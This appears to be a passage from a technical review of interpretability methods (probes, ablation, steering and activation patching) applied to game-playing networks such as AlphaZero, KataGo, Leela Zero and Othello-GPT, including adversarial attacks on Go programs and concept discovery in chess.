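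The bridge test has a more specific weakness. Once White has played A, the bridge is gone and Black must fill the one remaining cell. A bridge is useful because Black doesn't need to fill either cell until White plays in one of them. To test this, we could give Black a chain with an intact bridge in one place and an ordinary gap in another, and arrange White's pieces so that White wins by filling the gap. Black should fill the gap and leave the bridge alone. An agent that joins its groups wherever it can might play in the bridge instead and lose.

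### Dead cells and indifference

The agent did worse on the negative concepts. Even at the end of training, it made pointless moves in about 25% of the tests. Probes for these concepts also had lower selectivity, so the agent may never have fully learned them.

A dead-cell move is not always a mistake. If Black has several ways to win, Black may still be winning after wasting a move, and AlphaZero's training doesn't penalise the delay. Hex has no draws, so in every position one player is lost against perfect play, and no move can make that player's theoretical result worse. Lovering and colleagues recognise that the agent may waste moves simply because they don't change the outcome.

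The agent may play in dead cells because it doesn't recognise them or because doing so rarely changes the result. One could distinguish these explanations by counting only the dead-cell moves that turn a won position into a lost one. MoHex could identify these moves, since it can play perfectly on a 9×9 board. If the agent filled dead cells only when this didn't change the result, its behaviour would be consistent with recognising them. The low probe scores might have the same cause as the wasted moves, because training puts little pressure on the network to encode a distinction that rarely affects the result.

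### Ladders in Go

Strong Go programs provide clearer examples of failure because their mistakes lose games. Go players capture stones by filling all the adjacent empty points, called liberties. In a ladder, the defender has only one move that might save some threatened stones, and the attacker has only one move that renews the threat. The pattern repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. The attacker captures the whole chain if the ladder reaches the edge, but the defender escapes if the ladder runs into one of the defender's other stones, called a ladder breaker.

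Beginners learn about ladders early, yet ELF OpenGo, the self-play program from the Go probing study, often mishandled them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Lovering and colleagues cite the program's developers, Tian and colleagues (2019), as observing that it only partially mastered ladders. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as common to many Go programs, even with thousands of simulations per move. The developer of KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time, solved it by using ordinary code to work out the ladders and giving the network the answers as input. A successful ladder probe on KataGo might therefore only recover information that was in the network's input.

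Researchers have trained a ladder probe on ELF OpenGo itself. Ladders were one of four board patterns in the Go probing study, and probes decoded these patterns almost perfectly on average. So a program can play ladders badly even though patterns of this kind are easy to decode from its activations. However, the average doesn't give the score for ladders alone, and detecting a ladder is much easier than working out who wins it.

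*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examines how the network of Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, reads ladders. It compares 50 pairs of boards that differ in whether there is a ladder breaker. The policy head gave the attacker's next ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network can judge simple ladders correctly.

The study then ran the network on the board without a breaker, but copied in activations from the board with one. Copying a single channel (one 19×19 grid of activations) in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, which was enough to reduce the typical probability from 39.7% to about 6%. This is evidence of use that neither a probe nor a test of play could provide. However, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* covers only ladders in one direction with a simple breaker,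 so it explains part of how the network reads those ladders correctly, but not why programs misread more complicated ones.

### Cyclic groups in Go

KataGo can misjudge the safety of a group of stones that forms a closed loop. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a loop around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

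More search helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. Of ten decisive positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 simulations, it found a correct move in eight when given 500,000. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

In a much more precise test, Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the loop is complete in one position and broken in the other. The change leaves the best moves, the number of liberties and the safety of every group the same, and alters the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, so the loop itself must affect the evaluation. The Hex tests have no comparable pairs.

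David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that information travels around the loop and that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. In a comment on the Leela Zero study, he recommends looking at eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group. Two eyes make a group safe from capture, so counting one partial eye twice would make a doomed group look safe.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on these pairs but didn't train a probe for loops. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same channels also changed after KataGo had trained on cyclic positions, and they showed no unusual difference in a control pair where the loop was already broken in both positions. The channels might be detecting either loops or the mistaken evaluation that loops cause. The difference was fainter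 when the group was safe with or without the loop, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, but four pairs of positions are too few to decide.

KataGo's developer responded to the attack by starting a small share of self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then lost all 400 of its games against a retrained version with search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version with 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different loop. A behavioural test based only on the original adversary would have wrongly suggested that the retraining had completely succeeded.

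Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried stronger defences. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. They also replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in case the problem came from convolutions combining only neighbouring points. With the same amount of search, the transformer lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. To human players, the new loops differed only slightly from the old ones and were about equally easy to defend against.

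These results also bear on the Hex tests, in which the same procedure generated all 100 boards for a concept. An agent could learn to handle positions of that type without learning a rule that covers every case of the concept. Searching for positions that defeat the agent is a much harder test than sampling more boards from the same procedure.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, but poor play doesn't establish this, because a network could represent the loop and still misjudge whether the group is safe. We could train a probe on many pairs like those of Wang and colleagues, all using one style of loop, and test it on the other styles. If it worked on all of them, the information would be available in a general form, and the error would lie in how the network uses it. If it worked only on the style it was trained on, the network might encode each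 kind of loop separately, which would help explain why learning to defend against one kind gives so little protection against others.

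## Changing activations to test whether a concept is used

Even a successful probe for loops in KataGo couldn't show whether the information it decodes causes the mistaken evaluation. To test this, a researcher has to change the activations while the network runs.

### Ablation, steering and patching

In ablation, steering and activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a position up to some layer, edits that layer's activations z, and lets the remaining layers compute the output from the edited activations. The weights stay the same, so any difference from an ordinary run comes from the edit.

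Suppose a probe for the mate threat has found a direction d in the activations, scaled to length 1. The number d·z measures how far the activations extend in that direction. Ablation removes this component:

z′ = z − (d·z)d

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction:

z′ = z + αd

Patching replaces the component with its value in another position, called the donor:

z′ = z + (d·z_donor − d·z)d

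If a layer has only two activations, z = (2, 1), and the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), then d·z = 2, and ablation gives (0.8, −0.6). If d·z is 5 for the donor position, patching gives (3.8, 3.4). Steering with α = 3 gives the same result, so patching along a direction amounts to steering with α chosen to match a real position's value.

More often, researchers patch whole activations instead of a single direction, for example everything at one square or in one channel. This transfers every difference between the two positions, so they need pairs that differ in little besides the concept. The ladder experiment on Leela Zero used this method. Patching all 16,384 activations of an AlphaZero block would be pointless. Each block receives only the previous block's output, so the network would produce the donor position's moves and evaluation.

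### What a positive result requires

In the back-rank example, White can meet the threat of mate on d1 by playing h3. Suppose the policy head gives h3 a probability of 0.60, and ablating the mate-threat direction lowers it to 0.30. This drop alone is not strong evidence that the network uses the threat to choose the move. An equally large change in a random direction might lower the probability to 0.33, because any disturbance makes the network play worse.

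Log-odds are a convenient way to compare the two edits:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A policy head typically computes a score for each move and then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding 1 to a move's score raises its log-odds by exactly 1, whatever its probability was before. The concept edit lowers the odds of h3 from 3:2 to 3:7, a factor of 3.5, so the log-odds change by −ln 3.5 = −1.25. The random edit lowers the odds from 3:2 to 1:2, a factor of 3, so the log-odds change by −1.10. That leaves only about −0.15, or 12% of the concept edit's effect, as specific to the mate threat. This estimate is rough, because the effects of general damage and of losing the concept may not simply add.

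Comparing the concept edit with a single random edit isn't enough, because random edits vary in their effects. Suppose we try 99 random directions. If ten of them lower the log-odds by at least 1.25, as the concept edit did, the concept edit's effect is not unusual. If none does, the concept edit has the largest effect of the hundred, which would happen by chance only 1% of the time.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control. Among 16,384 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/128 with any given direction, so changing the activations along it barely affects whatever the network uses. The direction from an equally accurate probe for an unrelated concept would be a stricter control.

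If the network uses the concept, the edit should also change the probabilities of other moves. Removing the mate threat from the activations should make g3, which also gives the king an escape square, less likely, and make moves that ignore the danger more likely. Adding the direction in a similar position without a threat should have the opposite effect. General damage to the activations is unlikely to produce all of these changes.

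### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind used Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict a legal next move in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves, such as "D3, E3". Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on who owns each disc, but the model is never given the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games and could decode the contents of each square from its activations.

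They needed nonlinear probes to decode the board well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work if the labels describe each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and on whose turn it is, and, as with the opposite-coloured bishops, a weighted sum can't combine the two facts.

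Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, repeated the linear probing, reaching 99% accuracy, and then edited the board represented in the activations. For each edit, they picked a random occupied square and chose either to empty it or to switch its disc to the other player's. They kept only edits that gave a possible board with a different set of legal moves. They then added the probe's direction for the square's new content to the activations at the latest move, in every layer, and ran the model to predict the next move.

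To score an edit, they counted every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction that the move is legal, and compared these predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the edited board allows C4, E6 and F5, and the model predicts C4, F5 and D3, there are two errors, because E6 is missing and D3 is illegal. The baseline is the number of errors without an edit, when the predictions still fit the original board. Li and colleagues had reduced the average from a baseline of 2.68 errors to 0.12 with edits based on their nonlinear probes. Lee and colleagues report errors close to zero on 1,000 test games, even when they edited several squares at once.

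This is strong evidence that the model uses the concept. General damage could remove moves from the model's predictions, but it would be very unlikely to remove and add the particular moves that change when one disc is flipped. Lee and colleagues compared their edits with no edit rather than with edits in random directions, and they tried ten edit strengths on each test game. Choosing the best strength afterwards would make the errors look smaller, but this seems very unlikely to explain the result.

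The edits show that the model uses the contents of the squares to determine which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained it to predict which moves can follow, not to win, and their training games consisted of random legal moves, so training did not reward learning which moves are good. The edits don't show whether a network uses king safety to evaluate a position.

### Player skill in a chess language model

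Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the approach to chess. He trained a model only to predict the next character in written records of real games. He decoded the board from the model's activations with linear probes, then edited this internal representation and confirmed that the model uses it to produce legal moves.

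The training games came from players of all levels, so the model could also predict better by estimating how strong the players were. Karvonen decoded their skill from the model's activations. He then subtracted the average activations for weak players from those for strong players and added the result to the activations during play. This raised the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. The largest gain came in games that started with random moves, which presumably made the model expect weak play.

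This experiment measured playing strength instead of legality, but the model was trained to predict moves, not to win. Predicting a beginner's next move correctly often means predicting a bad one. Steering probably made the model imitate stronger players, which it could do only if it had already learned something about how they play. AlphaZero's training creates no such need to represent skill, since both players in its training games are the same program.

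### Structured probes for the Othello board

The linear probes for Othello-GPT amount to 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and its content. Lee and colleagues asked whether these directions share a common structure. Their probe learns a list of numbers r for each square and a list f for each of the three possible contents. It converts the activations into a matrix B and scores the claim that square s has content c as

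r_s · B f_c

This probe, with 52 numbers per square and 2 per content, also reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the linear probes to about the same size, the compressed probes reached only 85% accuracy.

The lists for the squares reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the probe were also next to it on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were.

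The probe was trained on board positions, so it might have learned this geometry from them instead of from Othello-GPT. To check, Lee and colleagues assigned a random vector to each combination of square and content, then added up the vectors for each board. A probe trained on these artificial activations also reached 99% accuracy, but rows and columns explained only 24% of the variation. Much of the geometry therefore seems to come from the network. A similar control would be useful in chess, where piece positions are also strongly correlated.

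Editing the board through the structured probe worked about as well as editing it through the linear probes. This confirms that the model uses the board but doesn't show which description of it is right. When the lists for the squares were long enough, the structured probe was just the linear one in another form, and even the compressed version gave nearly the same directions. So Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself stores squares and their contents separately.

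### A tic-tac-toe model trained by reinforcement learning

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train small general-purpose language models to choose good moves in tic-tac-toe. The model reads a description of the board, writes out its reasoning and gives its move. It receives a reward for following the format, for making a legal move and for making the best move, which a program finds by searching the entire game. This is closer to AlphaZero's training, although the reward still depends on each individual move rather than the result of the game.

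In their strongest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, training raised the share of best moves from 8.0% to 75.6% but barely changed decodability. Probes on a middle layer decoded whose turn it was with an AUC of 1.000 both before and after training. For the strategic situation, such as a forced win or a threat that the player must block, the AUC was 0.686 before and 0.684 after.

Nagar and Tan conclude that training added no information about these concepts and that the model learned to use what the prompt already states more. But the untrained model made a legal move only 11.7% of the time, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to turn a described board into a valid move. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they would miss anything the model works out while writing, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge.

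To find out where the model chooses its move, they built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the location of one of the opponent's pieces. Each board has a single best move, which is different for the two boards in a pair. They ran the model on one board and, at the point where it gives its answer, replaced its activations with those from the other board, the donor.

| Edit | Pairs in which the model chose the donor's best move |
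| --- | --- |
| None | 10 |
| Patch at layer 25 of 28 | 66 |

The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to change the move. The activations at layer 25 evidently contain much of what determines the answer. But layer 25 is only three layers from the output, and patching transfers everything at that point, so the result doesn't identify any concept the model used to reach its decision.

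As a further control, Nagar and Tan patched in activations from an unrelated board, and report that its move transferred in only 12 of 100 cases. They take this to show that the effect depends on the donor's board. But if layer 25 simply held a chosen move, we'd expect an unrelated board's move to transfer about as often as a paired board's. Perhaps the last three layers still compare the move with the board in the prompt and suppress moves that don't fit it.

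The absence of an effect in the middle layers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the patch replaced activations only where the model gives its answer. The original board remained in the activations for the prompt, and later layers could read it again from there. The model may well use what the middle layers compute about the board, but read it from other tokens.

Nagar and Tan also steered the model along the direction that separates boards where X moves from boards where O moves. The player to move was perfectly decodable, but the model never switched from one player's moves to the other's at any of the six layers or range of strengths they tried. The model may not use this direction, or it may still get the information from elsewhere, since the prompt states whose turn it is.

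The control with random directions doesn't settle this. According to the main text, random directions of the same size did disrupt the output, but the appendix mentions "extreme magnitudes". If only extreme edits had an effect, the control shows that the intervention could change the network's computation, but not that an edit of ordinary size would have revealed a direction the network uses.

### Activations outside their normal range

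An edit can produce activations that never occur in normal play. In the two-number example, ablation gave (0.8, −0.6). AlphaZero's blocks set negative results to zero, so no block could output −0.6. The next block never received such a value in training, so its response may have nothing to do with the concept.

Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the component with its average m over many positions, instead of removing it:

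z′ = z − (d·z − m)d

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to play chess with part of its reasoning in four "latent thoughts", lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. He then replaced these thoughts in several ways, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, and counted how many of the model's moves were legal in 100 positions.

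| Content of the four thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning (%) | Legal moves after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One averaged vector | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of similar size | 48 | 60 |
| None, positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the thoughts with random vectors of a normal size did no harm, so their content evidently doesn't matter for making legal moves. Zeros caused a collapse because the model had never encountered a vector of exact zeros. Testing only zeros would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model depends heavily on its thoughts. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests after reinforcement learning on 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts or replacing them with padding caused a small but statistically significant drop. Random and averaged vectors still had no detectable effect.

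These results come from a single training run at each stage and concern only whether moves are legal. The model matched Stockfish's preferred move in about 10% of positions, roughly as often as random legal moves would, so the tests can't show whether latent thoughts would help a model that chooses good moves.

Kshirsagar compares his results with those for Switch, a language model that solves mathematical problems. Replacing Switch's latent steps with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3% on a selected set of problems, and replacing them with random vectors of matched size reduced it by 9.5 percentage points. Switch's developers interpret these drops as evidence that the latent steps contribute to the solutions, while Kshirsagar interprets a similar ranking of edits as evidence that his model does not use the content. The 9.5-point drop is better evidence for the developers' view than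 the drop from zeros, because the random vectors at least have a normal size.

### Edits that change other concepts

A direction for one concept usually overlaps with directions for others. Suppose the directions for "the queen can be captured" and "the queen is pinned to the king" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Steering by 5 units along the first also moves the activations 3 units along the second. If the network's top move changes, we can't tell which concept caused the change.

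We could remove the overlap by steering only along the part of the first direction that is perpendicular to the second. But the rules of chess may not allow the concepts to change separately. In the example from McGrath and colleagues, the queen can't escape capture without exposing its king to check. If we edit the activations to represent the queen as safe and change nothing else, they represent a position that can't exist, and the network may respond to it differently than it does to real positions.

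McGrath and colleagues write that the best available solution is a model that generates inputs with chosen values of a concept. In chess, researchers can often make such inputs by hand, as Wang and colleagues did in Go when they changed one or two stones to complete or break a loop. Comparing the original and edited positions tests whether the concept affects the output but doesn't show which activations carry it, so these pairs are best used to choose donors for patching.

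### Patching that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network does not normally use that direction.

Let a be +1 if there is a mate threat and −1 if there isn't. Let b be a copy of a that the rest of the network ignores, and let c be 0 in every position. The next layer computes the score for h3 as

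score = a + 2c

In normal play the score is just a. Now take the direction that combines b and c equally. A probe on this direction predicts the threat perfectly, because b is a copy of it. Suppose the current position has no threat and the donor has one, so b is −1 in the first and +1 in the second. Patching along the combined direction raises both b and c by 1:

| | a | b | c | Score for h3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
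| Position without a threat | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Donor with a threat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position after patching | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score now matches the donor's exactly, so the direction is decodable and patching it has the predicted effect. However, the network never uses this direction in normal play. Patching b or c alone would change nothing, because the network ignores b and c is always 0. The combined patch works because it uses the information in b to switch on c, an otherwise inactive pathway.

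Comparing with random directions wouldn't expose this problem, because few of them would produce such a precise effect. In the example, the warning sign is that c takes a value it never has in real positions. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search tends to find these unused pathways.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree with this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argue that the illusions found in real networks result from how the directions were trained and evaluated.

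The dispute is partly about what an explanation has to achieve. If we want to control a network's moves, a direction that reliably changes them is useful even if the network doesn't normally rely on it. To show that the network uses a concept in its own play, we also need evidence that the pathway is active in ordinary positions. In the example, ablating a would provide that evidence, because a determines the score when the activations are unedited.

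### Why a null result is weak evidence

An edit may have no effect even though the network uses the concept. Suppose the network stores the mate threat in two places, m₁ and m₂, each equal to 1 when there is a threat, and scores h3 by the larger of the two:

score = 2 × max(m₁, m₂)

Ablating either m₁ or m₂ alone leaves the score at 2, which suggests that the ablated number is unused, but ablating both lowers the score to 0. A network can also compensate by recomputing a concept. If we remove the mate threat from block 10, the locations of the rook, king and pawns are still there, and block 12 may recompute the threat from them. This is a good reason to repeat the edit in every later block, as Lee and colleagues did with the layers of Othello-GPT.

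The measure may also be too coarse. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of h3 from 0.95 to 0.60, which reduces the log-odds by 2.5, twice as much as in the earlier example. The network would still play h3, so a researcher who counts only changed moves would record no effect. The steering test in tic-tac-toe has this weakness because it recorded only whether the model switched between X's moves and O's.

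Finally, the edit itself may not work. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this before drawing conclusions in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They studied a language model that discusses several candidate answers in writing before choosing one, and steered its activations in the direction that most increased their probe's score for a different candidate. To check the edit, they applied it just before the model gave its final answer, where they expected it to change that answer, but it changed none of 400 answers.

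Han and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the model uses the information, because the check failed. With a working method, 0 out of 400 would have put the true rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

They then replaced all the activations in the same layer just before the model mentioned one candidate with those from just before it mentioned another. The next mention changed to the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement activations came from a random point in the same text. So activations in this layer strongly affect what the model writes next. Han and colleagues caution that this is close to what we'd expect, because the activations just before a word must contain what the model needs to produce it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, but they hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

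A null result for a chess concept would be more convincing if the same method, at the same strength and in the same layer, changed the move when applied to something the network is known to use. Researchers have amplified concepts in AlphaZero, patched Leela's activations and edited the plans of a network that solves Sokoban puzzles. Edits that worked in those networks would be natural checks.

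## Concepts discovered in AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The probes and edits above all start from concepts people had already defined. If AlphaZero relies on an idea that no chess player has named, nobody can label positions with it or train a probe for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero's search selects with lines it rejects. They then tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn these ideas from examples. An earlier preprint version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes an experiment that edits AlphaZero's activations.

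### Finding a direction without labels

Schut and colleagues began with two late versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo points, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two policy heads favoured different moves. The network probably learned the concepts that decide these moves late in training, so they are less likely to be basic ideas like the value of a rook. In the preprint, they report working from 1,308 games and 3,974 positions.

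For each position they ran the search and took the line it preferred, up to some depth T. From the same search tree they also took weaker lines, which had lower value estimates or fewer visits. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary. The network processed every position in both lines, and they recorded the activations of one layer. If zₜ⁺ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ for those at step t of a weaker line, the candidate concept is the direction v that solves

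minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

As with the sparse probes, minimising the sum of absolute weights sets most of them to zero. Schut and colleagues call a concept dynamic if it belongs to a sequence of positions, and static if a single position is enough, as with the bishop pair. All the concepts they discovered are dynamic. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also use weaker lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves, which adds inequalities and narrows the choice of v.

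As printed, the problem has a trivial solution, because v = 0 makes both sides equal at every step. To get a useful direction, one has to require a margin, for example that v·zₜ⁺ exceed v·zₜ⁻ by at least 1. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the preferred line differs from the weaker one by (2, 1) at the first step and by (2, −1) at the second. The conditions are then

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

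Adding them gives v₁ ≥ 0.5, so the solution with the smallest total weight is v = (0.5, 0). The first activation is higher throughout the preferred line and gets all the weight. The second is higher at one step and lower at the next, so its weight is zero.

In a real layer, the existence of such a direction means very little. If the lines are ten steps deep and five weaker lines branch off at different moves, there are at most 50 inequalities, while v has 16,384 weights. Unless the differences between the lines are linearly dependent, some direction will satisfy all the inequalities, just as one would if the differences were random numbers. Schut and colleagues therefore treat the directions as candidates, and expect many to represent known ideas or apply to only one position.

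A direction might also represent something other than a plan, most obviously the network's own estimate of who is winning, since the search favors lines with high values. The network evaluates each position from the point of view of the player to move, so this estimate changes sign every turn and would normally violate some of the inequalities. But for concepts that concern only one side, Schut and colleagues compare only every second position, so a direction that represents the value estimate could satisfy all the inequalities.

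The link post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* groups the method with contrast-pair techniques for language models, which look for a direction that separates paired examples. It mentions Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods of this kind should scale to superhuman systems. They are attractive because nobody has to label an idea that people may not understand. But the pairs alone don't determine what the direction means, because it could represent anything that consistently differs between the preferred and rejected lines.

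A concept can also be dynamic without the network representing a whole plan when it processes the starting position. The search supplies the sequence of moves, and the network processes each position in a separate pass. The concept's direction may therefore describe something that appears on the board only after several moves.

### The teachability filter

A concept should help with positions other than the one it came from. To test this, Schut and colleagues looked for more positions where the preferred line scores higher on v than a weaker line at every step. They call these positions prototypes and split them at random into a training set and a test set.

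As a student, they used the latest checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same top move as the finished network, the teacher, in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it on the other prototypes to reduce

Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

Here each π is a policy head's distribution over moves, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The researchers then counted how often the student and teacher chose the same top move in the test positions. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

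For the concepts plotted in the paper, a student from training step 16,000 learned much more from the prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher on unseen prototypes as often as AlphaZero would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Memorising the training positions can't explain this, because the student was tested on different ones.

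The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link this figure to their rule for choosing a student, which required less than 20% agreement with the teacher. They don't separate the candidates that failed this requirement from those that a suitable student failed to learn, so we can't tell from the figure what share of candidates students tried and failed to learn.

Even when tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions. So at least part of their improvement wasn't specific to the concept. The prototypes were better training material for chess in general, perhaps because they contain more instructive decisions.

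A stricter control would use a random direction to pick training examples from the same pool of positions. Schut and colleagues write that a random direction would bring no improvement, but the comparison they plot uses random positions. A random direction would also pick out some prototypes, because two lines that diverge often keep differing in the same way for several moves, for example when White's queen has moved in only one of them. A direction that scores the preferred line higher at the first step then has a good chance of doing so at every step. If students learned just as much from examples chosen this way, the benefit would not depend on the discovered direction.

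### Rank and novelty

The other filter selects for novel concepts, which occur in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people. To check whether such concepts existed, Schut and colleagues first ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and calculated the rank of the activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations. For example, if a layer had three numbers and all its activations lay on one plane through zero, their rank would be 2.

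| Layer | Rank, grandmaster games | Rank, AlphaZero games | Largest possible rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last layer of the shared body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy layer) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues informally treat rank as a proxy for the number of concepts. At layers 19 and 23, the rank is higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games, with a difference of 412, or about 5%, at layer 19. They take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human games, and they searched those two layers for directions.

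The difference could simply mean that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues reject this explanation because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, but two sets of positions can have the same rank at the input and still differ in variety. Suppose the input holds two numbers, a and b, and a layer adds their product:

| Position | Input (a, b) | Layer (a, b, ab) |
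| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |

A set of games containing only positions 1 and 2 has rank 2 both at the input and in the layer. Adding position 3 leaves the input rank at 2 but raises the layer's rank to 3. The larger set contains a new combination of familiar features, and producing that combination needn't require new chess knowledge.

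The sample of 17,184 positions is larger than the number of activations in any layer, so the number of positions doesn't cap the rank. But a bigger sample could still raise the rank by including rarer patterns. The result also depends on the threshold below which the calculation treats variation as zero. To interpret a 5% difference, we would want to know how much the rank varies between two sets of human games, for example from different decades or with different openings.

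A more basic problem is that both ranks describe how AlphaZero's network responds to positions, and the positions in a player's games are an imperfect guide to what the player knows. Grandmasters might understand an idea that rarely arises because their opponents avoid it. They might also reach a position without noticing what AlphaZero would do there.

For the filter itself, Schut and colleagues calculated a novelty score for each direction:

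novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The uᵢʰ are the first k basis directions derived from the human games, and the uᵢᵃ are the first k from AlphaZero's games. The first term is the error left after rebuilding v from the human directions with the best weights βᵢ. The second is the error left when using AlphaZero's directions and the best weights γᵢ. A direction passes if the score is positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

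Only the sign of the score counts, so a direction passes if the human basis leaves an error of 40% and AlphaZero's basis leaves 39%. The comparison also favours AlphaZero because Schut and colleagues derived the directions from positions in its games. We'd expect directions found in one set of games to fit that set somewhat better, even if neither set contained anything unknown to people. One could measure this bias by running the procedure on human games and counting how many of the resulting directions are "novel" to humans by the same test.

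Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a discovered concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage. They consider a concept new if it applies such ideas in positions where people wouldn't normally think of them. This definition is reasonable, but their novelty score doesn't measure it directly.

### Amplifying human concepts in AlphaZero

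Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero uses a direction to choose its moves. The amplification experiment in the preprint comes closer. Schut and colleagues steered AlphaZero's activations along concept directions and measured how well it then solved puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, which groups chess puzzles by strategic theme. However, the experiment used the suite's human-labelled concepts rather than the discovered ones.

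Their edit both shrinks the existing activations and adds the concept direction, so it has the general form

z′ = (1 − s)z + rv

Here s is the proportion by which the edit shrinks the activations, and r is the amount of the direction v that it adds. The value of r increases with a strength setting β. At β = 0.01 the edit mostly shrinks the activations. Schut and colleagues report worse scores for larger values of β.

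An edit like this may not amplify the concept. Suppose z = (10, 5), the concept direction is (0, 1), and s and r are both 0.1. The result is (9, 4.6), so the activation in the concept's direction falls from 5 to 4.6. The concept becomes stronger only relative to the other activation, with the ratio rising from 0.50 to 0.51.

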